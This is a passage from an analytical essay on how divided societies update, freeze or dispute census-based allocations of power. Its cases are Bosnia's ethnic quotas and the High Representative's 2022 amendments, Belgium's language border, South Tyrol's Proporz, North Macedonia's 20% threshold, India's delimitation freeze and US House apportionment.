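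Only Bosnia's parliament can make those changes, and they need the approval of the House of Peoples, where every delegate holds a seat because of the existing list. In March 2025 the committee said it "deeply deplored" the lack of reform despite fifteen years of assurances, and warned that little time remained before the 2026 election.

### Ljubić: how many seats for each canton

The Croat politician Božo Ljubić brought the other important challenge, which concerned the Federation's upper house. The assemblies of the Federation's ten cantons elect the chamber's members. At the time, the chamber had 17 seats for each constituent people and seven for Others, and the election law gave each people one seat from every canton. Up to ten of a people's 17 seats were therefore spread evenly across the cantons, including those where almost no one from that people lived.

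This affected the vetoes at state level. The Croats in the Federation's upper house choose all five Croat delegates to the state House of Peoples. A Croat party whose voters were concentrated in a few cantons could lose influence over that choice to delegates from cantons with hardly any Croats.

In December 2016 Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled that the guaranteed seat in every canton, and the existing table of seats per canton, violated the constitution. The court gave parliament six months to bring the law into line (OHR 2022), but parliament did not do so. After the 2018 election, the Central Election Commission filled the chamber under its own rules. An instruction under the election law had already divided the seats by the 2013 census, according to Verfassungsblog (2022), a site on constitutional law. Part of the system thus moved to the 2013 census while the constitution still required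 the 1991 census.

### An update imposed from outside

The *High Representative*, an international official who oversees the civilian side of Bosnia's peace agreement, can change the country's laws without the consent of its politicians. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of countries and organisations supervising the peace, endorsed the High Representative's use of binding decisions.

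By 2022 the Federation had gone more than three years after an election without forming a new government. Its president had not nominated judges to its constitutional court, so the panel that handles vital-interest disputes could not work. Talks on electoral reform, with help from the EU and the United States, had ended without agreement. On 2 October 2022, just after polls closed in the next general election, High Representative Christian Schmidt amended the Federation's constitution and the election law.

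Schmidt enlarged the upper house from 58 members to 80, raising each constituent people's seats from 17 to 23 and the Others' from seven to 11. According to Avaz's *The High Representative imposes amendments to the BiH Election Law*, the aim was to correct the worst over-representation of cantons where a people has few members, while still letting every people have a delegate from every canton. Even if each people gives one seat to each of the ten cantons, it can now divide 13 seats by population, compared with seven before. The Others now also have enough seats for a delegate from every canton.

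A new clause requires the latest census for distributing these seats. Schmidt left the old clause in place for all other calculations, which produces the following division today:

| Posts | Basis for the shares | Since |
|---|---|---|
| State presidency | One seat per constituent people, no census | 1995 |
| State House of Peoples | Five seats per constituent people, no census | 1995 |
| Size of each group in the Federation's upper house | 23 seats per constituent people and 11 for Others, no census | October 2022 |
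| Seats per canton in the Federation's upper house | Latest census, currently 2013 | October 2022 in the constitution, earlier under election rules |
| Other Federation posts that depend on population data | 1991 census | 1990s |

Schmidt also changed what happens when politicians fail to agree. Under the Federation's original constitution, if either house rejected the joint candidates for president and vice-president, the groups had to reconsider their nominations, and the process could start again. Now any eleven delegates of a constituent people can nominate a candidate. If they nominate no one within 30 days, seven delegates are enough, and after 50 days only four. If parliament rejects the resulting list of candidates, the lower house can eventually elect a list alone. Obstruction becomes less useful with time, because a smaller part of the group can nominate a candidate without the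 rest.

The vital-interest veto in the Federation also became narrower. Previously, two-thirds of a group's delegates could declare any issue a vital interest. Schmidt removed that option and left only a list of defined subjects.

### Objections to the 2022 changes

Much of the criticism concerned the timing, because people had voted without knowing how the cantonal assemblies they were electing would fill the upper house. In an OHR report, Schmidt replied that he had waited for the polls to close out of respect for the voters' decision, and that his changes did not affect the counting. His reply answers the charge that he interfered in the campaign, but not the complaint that voters didn't know the rules.

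Agence Europe's *EU takes note of High Representative Schmidt’s decision to amend Federation’s constitution* (2022) quotes the EU's delegation in Bosnia as saying that Schmidt had acted alone and that such powers should be a last resort. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina to suspend both the amendments and the implementation of the election results, according to a decision by the court. The 80-seat chamber was still in place in November 2026.

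The content also drew criticism. Verfassungsblog's *Christian Schmidt's Stabilitocracy* (2022) argues that Schmidt did too little to unblock the Federation and entirely neglected the Strasbourg rulings. It proved right about the deadlock, since he had to intervene again in April 2023 before a Federation government could take office. But in his decision, Schmidt called implementation of the rulings overdue and asked for further reform with particular attention to the Others. He gave them more seats in the Federation's upper house, but the state constitution still barred them from the presidency.

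### Kovačević: the right to vote for anyone

Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, challenged the list as a voter. He complained to the Strasbourg court that he could not vote for his preferred candidates because the seats open to voters in the Federation were reserved for Bosniaks and Croats. On 29 August 2023 a chamber of the court ruled by six votes to one that the rules for both the presidency and the House of Peoples were discriminatory.

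This ruling would have required a bigger change than *Sejdić and Finci*. Bosnia could comply with much of the earlier judgment by opening the existing seats to more candidates. Kovačević's argument also challenged the division of voters between the Entities, which prevents someone in Sarajevo from voting for a candidate in Republika Srpska.

The Bosnian government's representatives asked the Court's Grand Chamber, a larger panel, to rehear the case. In June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared the application inadmissible, so the 2023 ruling never took effect. One reason was Kovačević's conduct, which included offensive remarks about the Court's president. He had also asked Sarajevo's city council to remove the word "Croat" from his online profile, then sent the Court the edited profile as proof that the government was wrong about his ethnicity. The other reason, which matters more for future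 cases, was that the judges held he had not shown a direct enough link between the rules and any harm to him as a voter, and was in effect asking for a general change to the constitution.

The judgment makes a similar challenge by an ordinary voter much harder, though it did not overturn *Sejdić and Finci* or find the rules acceptable. Joseph Marko, who had represented Kovačević, complained on Verfassungsblog (2025) that the Grand Chamber had in effect undone a case already decided on its merits.

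### The position in late 2026

Bosnia's presidency was still divided among the three peoples at the election of 4 October 2026. Mavrak (2026), in *Komšić*, reports that Darijana Filipović of HDZ BiH won the Croat seat. She beat Slaven Kovačević, the candidate of the outgoing member, Željko Komšić. Nationalist parties did well elsewhere too, according to RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout*.

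Enforcing the quotas means policing how people describe themselves. Federalna's *CIK BiH ovjerio kandidatske liste za izbor delegata* (2026) reports that the election commission rejected one candidate for the Federation's new upper house because she declared herself an Other, having been a Bosniak in the previous electoral cycle. The commission also rejected a candidate from a Serb group who had changed his declared identity during the current cycle. Such checks stop politicians from switching groups to win a reserved seat, but they also penalise people whose sense of identity has really changed.

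The outside authority is now deadlocked too. In July 2026 the Peace Implementation Council's steering board again failed to agree on a successor to Schmidt and kept Louis Crishock as acting High Representative, according to Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026). DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026) reports that the post still had no permanent holder at the end of October because of a dispute between the United States and the EU. An outsider can update a rule when local politicians are deadlocked, but only while the outsider's sponsors agree.

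The deadlock at state level continues. According to Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026), Crishock's office told the United Nations in October that obstruction was delaying laws, appointments and funding. The office blamed mainly the authorities in Republika Srpska and saw no progress on the conditions for its own closure.

### The price of ending the war

Defenders of the fixed shares argue that there would have been no peace agreement without them. In 1995 each side feared that the others would outvote it. The Grand Chamber's judgment describes the arrangements as designed to end the conflict by preventing decisions against the will of any constituent people's representatives.

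That fear still has some basis. Bosniaks are now about half the population, and Croats are 15%. If all seats were allocated by population, Croats could lose their influence over the state, and Serb leaders would have another argument for leaving it. The peace has also lasted three decades, though not only because of the fixed shares. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026) calls security "stable but fragile" and says the European Union's peacekeeping force still has a stabilising role.

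The need for a guarantee explains the vetoes better than it explains the exclusions. A Jewish or Roma member of the presidency would not take away the Croat or Serb delegates' power to block a law. But if anyone could run for the presidency, a smaller people could lose its seat, which is why its parties resist the change. Schmidt's 2022 decision suggests a compromise that would limit special guarantees for the constituent peoples to a few institutions, such as the House of Peoples. The three peoples would keep a veto there, and citizens of any background could run for the presidency.

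## Belgium, South Tyrol and North Macedonia: ending the count, repeating it, and disputing it

Lebanon and Bosnia have kept using old census figures long after their populations changed. Regular updates have had mixed results in three other divided societies. Belgium used to adjust its language border according to a count held every ten years, but abolished the count in 1961 because it was causing conflict. The Italian province of South Tyrol still allocates public posts according to a repeated count of its language groups. In North Macedonia, where some minority rights depend on a 20% share of the population, the authorities abandoned one census partway through and politicians disputed the next.

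### Belgium's moving language border

Most people in northern Belgium (Flanders) speak Dutch, and most in the south (Wallonia) speak French. Brussels lies on the Flemish side but has become mainly French-speaking. After independence in 1830, a French-speaking elite ran the whole country in French. The Dutch-speaking majority won official status for its language in stages.

Belgian censuses asked about language from 1846. At first the answers had no political consequences, according to Goetvinck (2009). A law of 1932 then tied the language status of each commune, or municipality, to the latest count:

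| Residents who speak the other national language | What the commune had to do |
|---|---|
| Under 30% | Work only in its existing language |
| 30% to 50% | Keep that language internally, but serve the public in both |
| Over 50% | Switch its own working language, which moved the language border |

The sixteen communes of the Brussels area stayed bilingual regardless of the count. Rillaerts (2010), in *La frontière linguistique, 1878-1963*, notes that the 30% threshold was high enough to exclude every large Flemish city. An earlier law had given local councils a say in their commune's language, but the 1932 law removed nearly all of it.

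On paper this was an excellent update rule. It relied on a regular official count, and updates took effect without a new vote. It had support on both sides and passed the lower house by 122 votes to 19, with 24 abstentions. When the rule was first applied, using the 1930 results, public services shifted towards French in nine communes and towards Dutch in six, according to Rillaerts's lists.

### Why the 1947 results caused a crisis

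The German occupation reduced the 1940 census to a head count, so the next language figures came from 1947. In the seventeen years between the two language counts, Brussels had spread into the surrounding communes and many people had moved for industrial work. Under the 1932 law, 25 communes had to change status, 24 of them in favour of French. In ten communes the majority language had changed to French. Two villages in Voeren, a rural area near Liège, were due to go straight from Dutch-only to French-only administration.

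Some results were extremely close. Wezembeek-Oppem, outside Brussels, had 1,137 French speakers among 3,794 residents, or 29.97%, and two more French speakers would have put it over the 30% line. In Evere, Rillaerts puts French speakers at 48.48% and Dutch speakers at 48.24%, while Goetvinck puts French speakers above 50%.

When the preliminary figures came out in 1949, opponents complained to the commission that supervised the law, and the authorities held back the results for 44 communes. Successive governments then put off a decision. French speakers demanded publication, while Flemish associations wanted the results withheld permanently. A new government published them in June 1954, seven years after the count.

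Flemish critics said that many bilingual people had called themselves French speakers out of shame, because the public associated the Flemish movement with wartime collaboration. They also accused local politicians and census officials of manipulating the answers. Rillaerts finds little support for the first claim. Shame should have raised the French share all along the border, but the Dutch share rose in twenty mixed communes.

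Rillaerts accepts that some manipulation took place but doubts that it decided many results. Later evidence, including the language people chose for their identity cards, confirmed most of the new majorities. In Voeren, French-speaking parties won all seven local elections between 1964 and 1994. But he finds the sudden shifts in three other communes suspicious, including the historically Flemish town of Enghien. French speakers had also alleged manipulation of the 1930 count in Voeren, saying that a Flemish priest had diverted census forms.

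The Flemish movement's third argument was that each place has a language of its own, and that newcomers should adapt to it. On this view, even a perfectly accurate census was the wrong way to set a commune's language, because it rewarded people for moving in without adapting.

Parliament applied most of the census results in 1954 but made some exceptions. It added three communes to bilingual Brussels, although the 1932 law would have made them French-speaking with services in Dutch. It also named five communes that would keep services in Dutch whatever the census showed. Rillaerts thinks these exceptions made the 1932 law politically unworkable, because the losers of any future count could demand the same treatment.

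### How Belgium ended the count

Flemish groups now campaigned to abolish the language question. In late 1959 the government asked a commission to design an "objective" language census, but the commission collapsed the following May when all its Dutch-speaking members resigned. The government then took the language question out of the census planned for December 1960.

Between 162 and 183 Flemish mayors still sent back the census forms because they were in both languages. Campaigners feared that officials would secretly count speakers of each language by noting which version people filled in. The protest delayed the census by a year, and in July 1961 parliament banned questions about language from it. The ban covered only that census, but Goetvinck found in 2009 that Belgium had published no official language figures since.

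In November 1961 the government introduced a bill to stabilise the limits of the language regions, the *Projet de loi modifiant les limites de provinces, arrondissements et communes* (Chambre des Représentants, 1961). The resulting law of 1962 replaced the percentages with lists of named communes, which only a new law could change. It moved 25 communes into French-speaking districts and 24 into Dutch-speaking ones. Another list gave 25 communes "facilities", meaning public services in the second language.

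The boundary of Brussels took another year to settle. The government proposed enlarging the bilingual area from 19 communes to 25, and the Flemish Christian Democrats threatened to leave the coalition. The prime minister offered his resignation, but the king refused it. Party leaders then met for twelve hours at the castle of Val-Duchesse and agreed to keep Brussels at 19 communes and provide language facilities for French speakers in the six surrounding communes.

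### What the freeze settled and what it left open

The fixed border ended the fights over counting. People could no longer gain a commune by persuading neighbours to give a particular answer, and Flemish communes near Brussels no longer risked losing their status every ten years. The border was still in the same place in 2010, when Rillaerts published his study.

But one side had imposed the freeze on the other. Dutch-speaking deputies backed the 1962 law by 95 votes to 2, while French-speaking deputies opposed it by 54 to 35, mainly because it moved Voeren to a Flemish province even though the 1947 census had found a French-speaking majority there. Parliament used the 1930 figures for Voeren, the 1947 figures for some other places and the wishes of local councils in two communes. Rillaerts found no consistent principle behind the final list.

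Voeren remained a serious source of conflict until the end of the century. French speakers lost their majority on its council in 2000, after Flemish authorities invested heavily in Dutch-language schools and people from the Netherlands moved there and gained the right to vote in local elections.

Around Brussels the population kept moving in the other direction. By 2010 four of the six communes with facilities had entirely French-speaking governing majorities. Since 2006 the Flemish government had refused to appoint three elected mayors there because they had sent election notices in French without waiting for each resident to ask. The parties were also still fighting over an electoral district that joined Brussels to its Flemish surroundings.

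The border also came to matter more after parliament fixed it. In 1962 it mainly determined which language officials used. Belgium later became a federation and used the same line to divide its self-governing regions, so a commune's side of the border now determined which government ran many of its affairs. Few French-speaking politicians had foreseen this when they accepted the list. By then the line was also harder to change, because a 1970 constitutional reform required some language laws to win a two-thirds majority and a majority within each language group, which the 1962 law would have failed to do.

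There is still a good case for Belgium's decision to end the count. The count had become a contest that one side expected to keep losing, and its results affected how people answered. Belgium also ended it openly, by a vote in parliament, and gave some minorities guaranteed services in return. But the decision left a lasting grievance in places where the language border does not match the population, and Belgium has no reliable figures on how many people this affects.

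### South Tyrol: posts in proportion

South Tyrol is a mostly German-speaking province that Italy took from Austria after the First World War. Its Italian-speaking population grew in the 1920s and 1930s because Mussolini encouraged southern Italians to move there, according to the Province of Bolzano's *Autonomy*. A third group speaks Ladin, an old Romance language. A decree of July 1976 introduced the *Proporz*, which divides public posts among the three groups in proportion to their size. UnserTirol24's *50 Jahre Proporz* (2026) credits the system with closing the gap in public employment that Fascism had left for German and Ladin speakers.

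Residents who are Italian citizens declare which language group they belong to. Anonymous declarations in the language census determine the size of each group. A separate, named declaration proves membership when a person applies for a reserved post. People who feel they belong to none of the three groups can affiliate themselves with one for official purposes.

According to the encyclopedia article *South Tyrol*, German speakers made up 57.6% of the population in 2024, Italian speakers 22.6% and Ladin speakers 3.7%. The remaining 16.1%, mainly recent immigrants, are not in any of the three groups. The quota is based only on the three groups, which together make up 83.9% of the population, so the German share of posts is 57.6 ÷ 83.9, or about 69%.

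| Group | Share of declarations, 2011 | Share of declarations, 2024 | Posts out of 100, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69% | 69% | 69 |
| Italian | 26% | 27% | 27 |
| Ladin | 5% | 4% | 4 |

If a public body had 100 posts to share out, the new count would move one post from the Ladin group to the Italian group. A shift that small is easy to accept, and moving another post would take several thousand changed declarations. South Tyrol is therefore only limited evidence for regular counting, since its system has not recently been tested by anything like the change in Lebanon.

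The quota gives people a reason to declare strategically. If posts for German speakers attract few applicants and posts for Italian speakers attract many, someone who grew up with both languages has a better chance of getting one by declaring as a German speaker. Critics suspect that some people do this, but the available figures aren't enough to tell how many do. In Italy's national school tests, fewer than 60% of South Tyrol's pupils say they mainly speak German at home, well below the 69% in the table. Much of the gap exists because the tests include the children of immigrants. Many pupils also live in homes where the family speaks both German and Italian, so either declaration could be honest.

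In 1995 the authorities barred Alexander Langer, a Green politician who campaigned against dividing the province by language, from standing for mayor of Bolzano, the capital, because he had refused to declare a group in the 1991 census. The number of people with roots outside the three groups is growing. According to Istat (2026), Italy's statistics office, 1,966 foreign residents of the province became Italian citizens in 2024. They have to choose one of the three groups to use the rights that depend on a declaration, though these groups may have little to do with their background.

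Defenders see the quota as protection that the German and Ladin minorities still need within Italy. UnserTirol24's *Minderheitenschutz ist kein Privileg* (2026) describes the quota as constantly under attack, including for being too rigid.

The system also depends on careful handling of very sensitive records. The courthouse in Bolzano stores the named declarations on paper, and part of the building collapsed on 16 July 2026. The province issued an interim rule so that recruitment could continue, according to Südtirol News' *Übergangsregelung für Sprachgruppenzugehörigkeitserklärung erlassen* (2026). People could not obtain their declarations again until 2 November, according to UnserTirol24's *Sprachgruppenzugehörigkeitserklärungen bald wieder möglich* (2026). One German-speaking party wants digital records, which would be easier to access after an accident but would need strong protection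 against leaks.

### North Macedonia: everything depends on 20%

North Macedonia came close to civil war in 2001, when ethnic Albanian rebels fought government forces. The Ohrid Agreement ended the fighting and gave minorities new rights, some of which depend on a group having a 20% share of the population. Those rights include using the group's language in official correspondence and quotas for public administration jobs, according to WTOP's *North Macedonia's population shrank by nearly 10% since 2002* (2022). The 20% threshold also applies within each municipality, so a group that is small nationally can qualify locally.

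The next census after 2002 was due in 2011, but the authorities abandoned it partway through. *North Macedonia Holds First Census in 20 Years* (2021) attributes this to ethnic politics. The immediate dispute was over whether to count people who had been abroad for more than a year. Many Albanians work in western Europe, so including absent family members would raise the Albanian share. The state census commission could not agree on how to apply the rules and resigned while the count was under way. The 2002 figures stayed in use for another decade.

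The country finally completed a census in September 2021, after postponing it from April because of the pandemic. It produced two sets of figures, which Civil Today's *Total population 2,097,319 people, of whom 54.21 percent Macedonians* (2022) reports together:

| Who is included | Total | Macedonians | Albanians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,836,713 | 58.4% | 24.3% |
| Residents and people abroad | 2,097,319 | 54.2% | 29.5% |

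About two-thirds of the people counted abroad were Albanian. Albanians were well above 20% with or without them, and had a margin of roughly 79,000 people among residents alone, so the choice of total did not affect their national rights. The choice still caused a dispute. Exit's *Macedonian Census Reveals 29% Ethnic Albanians* criticized the statistics office for leaving the larger total out of its summary and presenting only the residents.

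The margins are thinner locally. Albanians make up 22.8% of the population of Skopje, the capital, according to Euronews Albania's *North Macedonia census reveals over 29% of the population is Albanian*. In a municipality of 10,000 people, a group qualifies with 2,000 members but not with 1,999. Counting a few families who live abroad can therefore decide the language rights of a whole town, so each side has good reason to dispute every doubtful case. An AI developer just below a compute threshold has a similar reason to argue about what counts as training.

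Politicians took positions before the count began. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *North Macedonia, the census does not quell the controversy* reports that Albanian and Turkish groups said they would reject a result below a certain percentage. Other people boycotted the census, claiming that the government had rigged it. As a result, 132,269 residents, about 7% of the total, had no declared ethnicity. If all of them were Albanian, the Albanian share of residents would be 31.5%, and if none were, it would remain 24.3%. The boycott therefore left the size of the Albanian share uncertain, but it was above the 20% line in either case.

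The Council of Europe's *Fifth Opinion* on minority rights in North Macedonia found only minor irregularities in how the census was carried out, but completing the count did not end the argument over its consequences. A challenge to the law on the use of languages has been before the Constitutional Court since 2019. The judges decided to hear it only with all nine members present, and two seats are empty (Alsat, *Bllokohet Gjykata Kushtetuese?*, 2026). By July 2026, Parliament had still not voted on a candidate for one of those seats. In September, the court's president could not say when it would hear the case (Trajkovski, *Ligji për Gjuhët në ngërç*, 2026).

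### What makes a count acceptable

Some of these disputes were avoidable. The parties need to agree on whom to include before anyone can guess the result. The Lebanese and Bosnian censuses also ran into disputes over people abroad, which are easier to settle in a law passed years ahead than in a commission that is already counting. People also need to be able to answer privately, and someone other than the government of the day should control when the results come out. Belgium's ministers held back their figures for years, which gave both sides time to organise, while North Macedonia published its results within six months.

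The rule that uses the figures matters as much as the count. When posts are allocated by share, as in South Tyrol, a small error has little effect on each group. With a cut-off of 20% or 30%, the same error can remove a right altogether. A gradual scale would reduce the effect of such errors. For example, a commune could add services in a second language step by step as the minority grows, and withdraw them only after two low counts in a row. Such a scale would suit services better than a commune's official language, because there are few options between one language and two.

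Good design can't help much when one community expects to lose every count. The Flemish around Brussels were in that position after 1947, and an honest count would only have confirmed their expectation. Ending the count can then be the better choice, if the losers get something in return and the arrangement can be reopened. Belgium only partly met the first condition and rejected a chance to meet the second. During the 1963 talks, the Christian Democrats' president proposed trying the special status of the six communes around Brussels for three years and then reviewing it, but the Flemish Socialists insisted on a permanent settlement.

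## India and the United States: suspended redistribution of seats between regions

The constitutions of India and the United States require seats in the national legislature to be redistributed among the states using census results. In both countries the census went ahead, but legislators did not redistribute the seats. The US Congress failed to pass the law needed to do so after the 1920 census. India's parliament suspended the requirement in 1976 by amending the constitution, and in December 2026 it voted to extend the suspension to 2051.

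### India's freeze on the 1971 census

India's constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to its population. After every census, India is meant to reallocate the seats and redraw the constituencies, a process called delimitation. It did this after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, and the house grew from 494 seats to 522 and then 543 (Patel, 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*).

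In 1976, during a state of emergency, India's parliament amended the constitution to freeze each state's number of seats at the 1971 level until the first census after 2000. National policy promoted family planning, and without the freeze, states that succeeded at it would have lost seats to states that had done less. The next government repealed much of the amendment but kept the freeze.

In 2001 India's parliament extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, a briefing from the research group PRS, note that the official purpose was to motivate state governments to stabilise their populations. Only the division of seats between states stayed frozen. Within each state, a commission redrew the constituencies using the 2001 census and finished in 2008.

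In 1971 Uttar Pradesh, in the north, and Kerala, in the far south, each had slightly more than a million people per seat. Uttar Pradesh's population has grown much faster since. The table uses the 2011 census, the latest India has published, and Surya and Sriram's projections for the two population-based distributions.

| Distribution | Uttar Pradesh: seats | Uttar Pradesh: people per seat | Kerala: seats | Kerala: people per seat |
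|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen shares, as now | 80 | 2.50 million | 20 | 1.67 million |
| By population, house the same size | 89 | 2.25 million | 15 | 2.23 million |
| By population, about 50% more seats | 133 | 1.50 million | 22 | 1.52 million |
| Frozen shares, 50% more seats | 120 | 1.67 million | 30 | 1.11 million |

Under the freeze, a resident of Kerala has about one and a half times as much representation as one of Uttar Pradesh. Redistribution would remove nearly all of that difference, but Kerala would lose a quarter of its seats. In a larger house, Kerala would gain two seats and Uttar Pradesh would gain 53. Surya and Sriram's projections imply that the five southern states' combined share of the house would fall from 23.8% to about 20.5%.

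The freeze was due to end about four years sooner than its designers probably expected. India normally holds a census at the start of each decade, so the first one after 2026 should have been in 2031. But the government postponed the 2021 census because of the pandemic, and the count now under way has a reference date of 1 March 2027, which makes it the first census after 2026.

### Two amendments in 2026

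In April 2026 the government tried to end the freeze before the new census through the Lok Sabha's *The Constitution (One Hundred and Thirty-First Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026). The stated aim was to bring in a quota of one-third of seats for women. Parliament had approved the quota in 2023 but tied it to a delimitation after the next census. Surya and Sriram thought this delimitation was unlikely to be ready for the 2029 election. The bill would raise the maximum size of the house from 550 to 850 and allocate seats by population again, using the 2011 census for the time being.

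It would also have changed the update rule by letting Parliament decide by ordinary law when to redistribute seats and which census to use. Surya and Sriram point out that this takes only a simple majority, so a government could have picked the date and the figures that suited it. Law and Other Things' *Delimitation and the 1976 Settlement* also describes this change from a periodic duty to a discretionary power.

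The bill received 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 needed for a two-thirds majority. According to Varma's *Delimitation Passed; Now Ensure Neutral Boundaries* (2026), the government then kept the parliamentary session formally open so it could recall members at short notice, and spent the next seven months winning over regional parties.

The version of the amendment reintroduced in November dropped the redistribution of seats between states. *From Population-Based Redistribution To 50% Seat Hike* (Sam, 2026) compares it with the earlier version. Every state now gets 50% more seats, and each state's share stays based on the 1971 census until 2051. Boundaries within each state will follow the latest census published when the amendment takes effect, probably the 2011 census.

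The law minister calculated that the five southern states would go from 129 of 543 seats (23.76%) to 195 of 816 (23.90%), according to IANS's *Delimitation seeks to maintain the current ratio of seats among states* (2026). The tiny gain in share seems to come from rounding up. Tamil Nadu's 39 seats, for example, would become 58.5 before rounding.

The Lok Sabha passed the amendment on 1 December by 363 votes to 166. *Lok Sabha Passes Delimitation, Quota Bills 363–166 Amid Cross-Voting* (Pandey, 2026) reports that opposition parties alleged horse-trading and intimidation. The upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65. *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the DMK and the AIADMK, longtime rivals in Tamil Nadu, both voted in favour. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister had already backed the 50% increase in seats, according to *Delimitation Bill Proposes 50%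 Seat Increase Across States, 25-Year Freeze* (Open Magazine, 2026). At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the amendment before the president can sign it, but the ruling coalition governs 20 states.

The DMK's rivals in Tamil Nadu accused it of betraying its principles, but voting against the November bill would not have preserved the freeze. Under the existing constitutional text, the duty to redistribute seats by population returns once the government publishes the 2027 census, and southern parties could not have stopped that without a two-thirds majority of their own.

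Enlarging the house also affects other rules that refer to its size. The constitution limits the number of ministers to 15% of the Lok Sabha, so the maximum will rise from 81 to about 122. The upper house keeps its fixed limit of 250 members, so it will carry less weight when the two houses settle a disagreement over an ordinary bill in a joint sitting.

Much of the argument is now about the new boundaries. The central government will set up the commission that draws them, which will be led by a serving or former Supreme Court judge. Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026) reports fears that the ruling party will manipulate the boundaries.

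### Whether the freeze is fair

Defenders of the freeze say that the southern states followed national policy and should not lose influence for it. Patel adds that these states contribute more to the national government's revenue. The south also has little protection elsewhere in the system, because India's upper house gives more populous states more seats, unlike the US Senate, where every state has two.

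Opponents of the freeze reply that it takes representation away from individual voters in the north, who did not choose their state's birth rate. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) argues that the new amendment may leave the north underrepresented, because its electorate has grown steadily since 2004 and overtaken the south's. The 2011 figures probably understate the gap.

The original purpose of the freeze has also weakened. India's national health survey of 2019–21 found a fertility rate of 2.0 children per woman, slightly below the level that keeps a population stable. Even in 1976, couples in Bihar probably would not have had fewer children to protect their state's seats in parliament, although a state government might have run a better family planning programme.

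The stronger case for the freeze today is regional balance. India's states are very different, and the south has reason to fear a parliament that northern voters control. That concern supports guaranteeing some minimum level of representation, but it doesn't justify using the population shares of 1971. India has already taken a different approach to dividing tax revenue among the states. The Fifteenth Finance Commission, which advised on the division, switched to 2011 population figures and gave separate weight to success in lowering fertility. The states could see and debate how much that success counted, while the population figures could be updated.

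### The United States after 1920

Congress redistributed seats in the House of Representatives after every census from 1790 to 1910. It usually also made the House larger, so that few states lost seats. By 1920 the House had 435 members, many of whom thought it was big enough. Keeping it at 435 meant taking 12 seats from 11 mostly rural states and giving them to eight faster-growing ones, above all California, Michigan and Ohio.

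In January 1921 the House passed a bill to redistribute its seats among the states, but the bill died in the Senate. Further attempts failed for most of the decade. The 1920 census was the first to find more Americans in towns and cities than in the countryside, and rural members questioned the count. They said officials had counted in January, when many farm workers were away, and that wartime jobs had drawn people to the cities temporarily. Some objected to counting immigrants who were not citizens. Mathematicians also disagreed about how to round fractions of a seat. Some of these objections were reasonable, but each was also a reason to wait, and the old distribution applied in the meantime.

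The slow-growing states gained from the delay. California and Iowa had 11 seats each throughout the 1920s. By 1930 California had about 516,000 people per seat and Iowa had 225,000, a wider gap than the one between Uttar Pradesh and Kerala after forty years. Five congressional elections were held with the old seat counts. The counts also affected the presidential elections of 1924 and 1928, because a state's electoral votes depend on its seats in Congress.

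### The formula of 1929

Congress ended the deadlock in June 1929, ten months before the next census. Under the new act, the president would report each state's population and the number of seats it was due in a House of the existing size. If Congress did not pass a different distribution by the end of its session, seats would be distributed by the formula Congress had last used. States that stood to lose seats could no longer keep them by preventing a vote, and needed a majority to stop the change.

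In the first redistribution under the act, California went from 11 seats to 20, and 21 states lost 27 seats between them. Congress simplified the procedure in 1941 and adopted the formula still in use. Every state gets one seat, and the other 385 go out one at a time, each to the state with the highest value of

P ÷ √(n × (n + 1))

where P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already has. The value falls each time a state receives a seat, so other states overtake it. After the 2020 census, the last seat came down to Minnesota's eighth or New York's twenty-seventh. Minnesota's value was 5,709,752 ÷ √(7 × 8), or about 762,998, and New York's was 20,215,751 ÷ √(26 × 27), or about 762,994. New York lost the seat for want of 89 residents. It had no practical way to block the result, and the new distribution took effect.

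A relative compute threshold would be automatic in the same way, and the American experience suggests that people would then argue about the formula and its inputs. In 1941 the choice of formula decided whether one seat went to Michigan or Arkansas, and Congress divided largely along party lines. In 2020 President Trump ordered officials to leave immigrants without legal status out of the population totals used in the formula, but his successor withdrew the order before it had any effect.

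The formula also updates only the states' shares of House seats. The House still has 435 voting members, so the average number of people per seat has risen from about 280,000 in 1930 to 761,000 in 2020. The 1929 act set no rules for district boundaries within states, although earlier laws had required districts of roughly equal population. State legislatures could therefore leave those boundaries unchanged indefinitely.

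### Tennessee's districts of 1901

Tennessee's constitution required legislators to redistribute the seats in the state legislature every ten years according to the number of voters. They did so in 1901 and then stopped for sixty years. Over that time the number of eligible voters grew from 487,380 to 2,092,891, and the cities grew fastest.

By 1960, according to figures in the Supreme Court's opinions in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), 37% of Tennessee's voters elected 20 of the 33 state senators, and 40% elected 63 of the 99 members of the lower house. To correct this, rural legislators would have had to vote away some of their own seats. Voters could not bypass the legislature, because Tennessee had no procedure for citizens to put a law on the ballot. In 1956 the state's highest court had refused to intervene, reasoning that if the 1901 law was invalid, Tennessee would have no lawful legislature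 to pass a new one.

Federal courts had mostly treated disputes over unequal districts as political questions for legislatures to settle. Charles Baker, an official from the county that includes Memphis, sued anyway. In March 1962 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that federal courts could hear his claim that such districts denied voters the equal protection of the laws. The Court did not specify how equal districts had to be until 1964, when it ruled in *Reynolds v. Sims* that districts for both houses of every state legislature must have roughly equal populations.

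Tennessee's legislators adopted new districts within months of the 1962 decision. A federal court found them inadequate, and litigation continued for several more years. By the end of the decade, nearly every state had redrawn its map.

Justice Frankfurter warned in his *Baker* dissent that judges would have to choose between theories of representation. They mostly avoided that choice in cases about unequal populations, because they could compare districts by simple arithmetic. They had much more trouble with districts of equal population that a party had drawn to its own advantage, and in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) the Supreme Court decided that federal courts could not hear those cases. Indians who worry about the new constituency boundaries have a similar problem, because constituencies with equal populations can still be drawn unfairly.

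### What happens when legislators do nothing

The American formula has the best record of the three methods. It has produced a redistribution after all ten censuses since 1930, including several in which powerful states lost a number of seats. It works because the seats move even if Congress does nothing. But whatever Congress left out of the formula, such as the size of the House, has hardly changed in almost a century.

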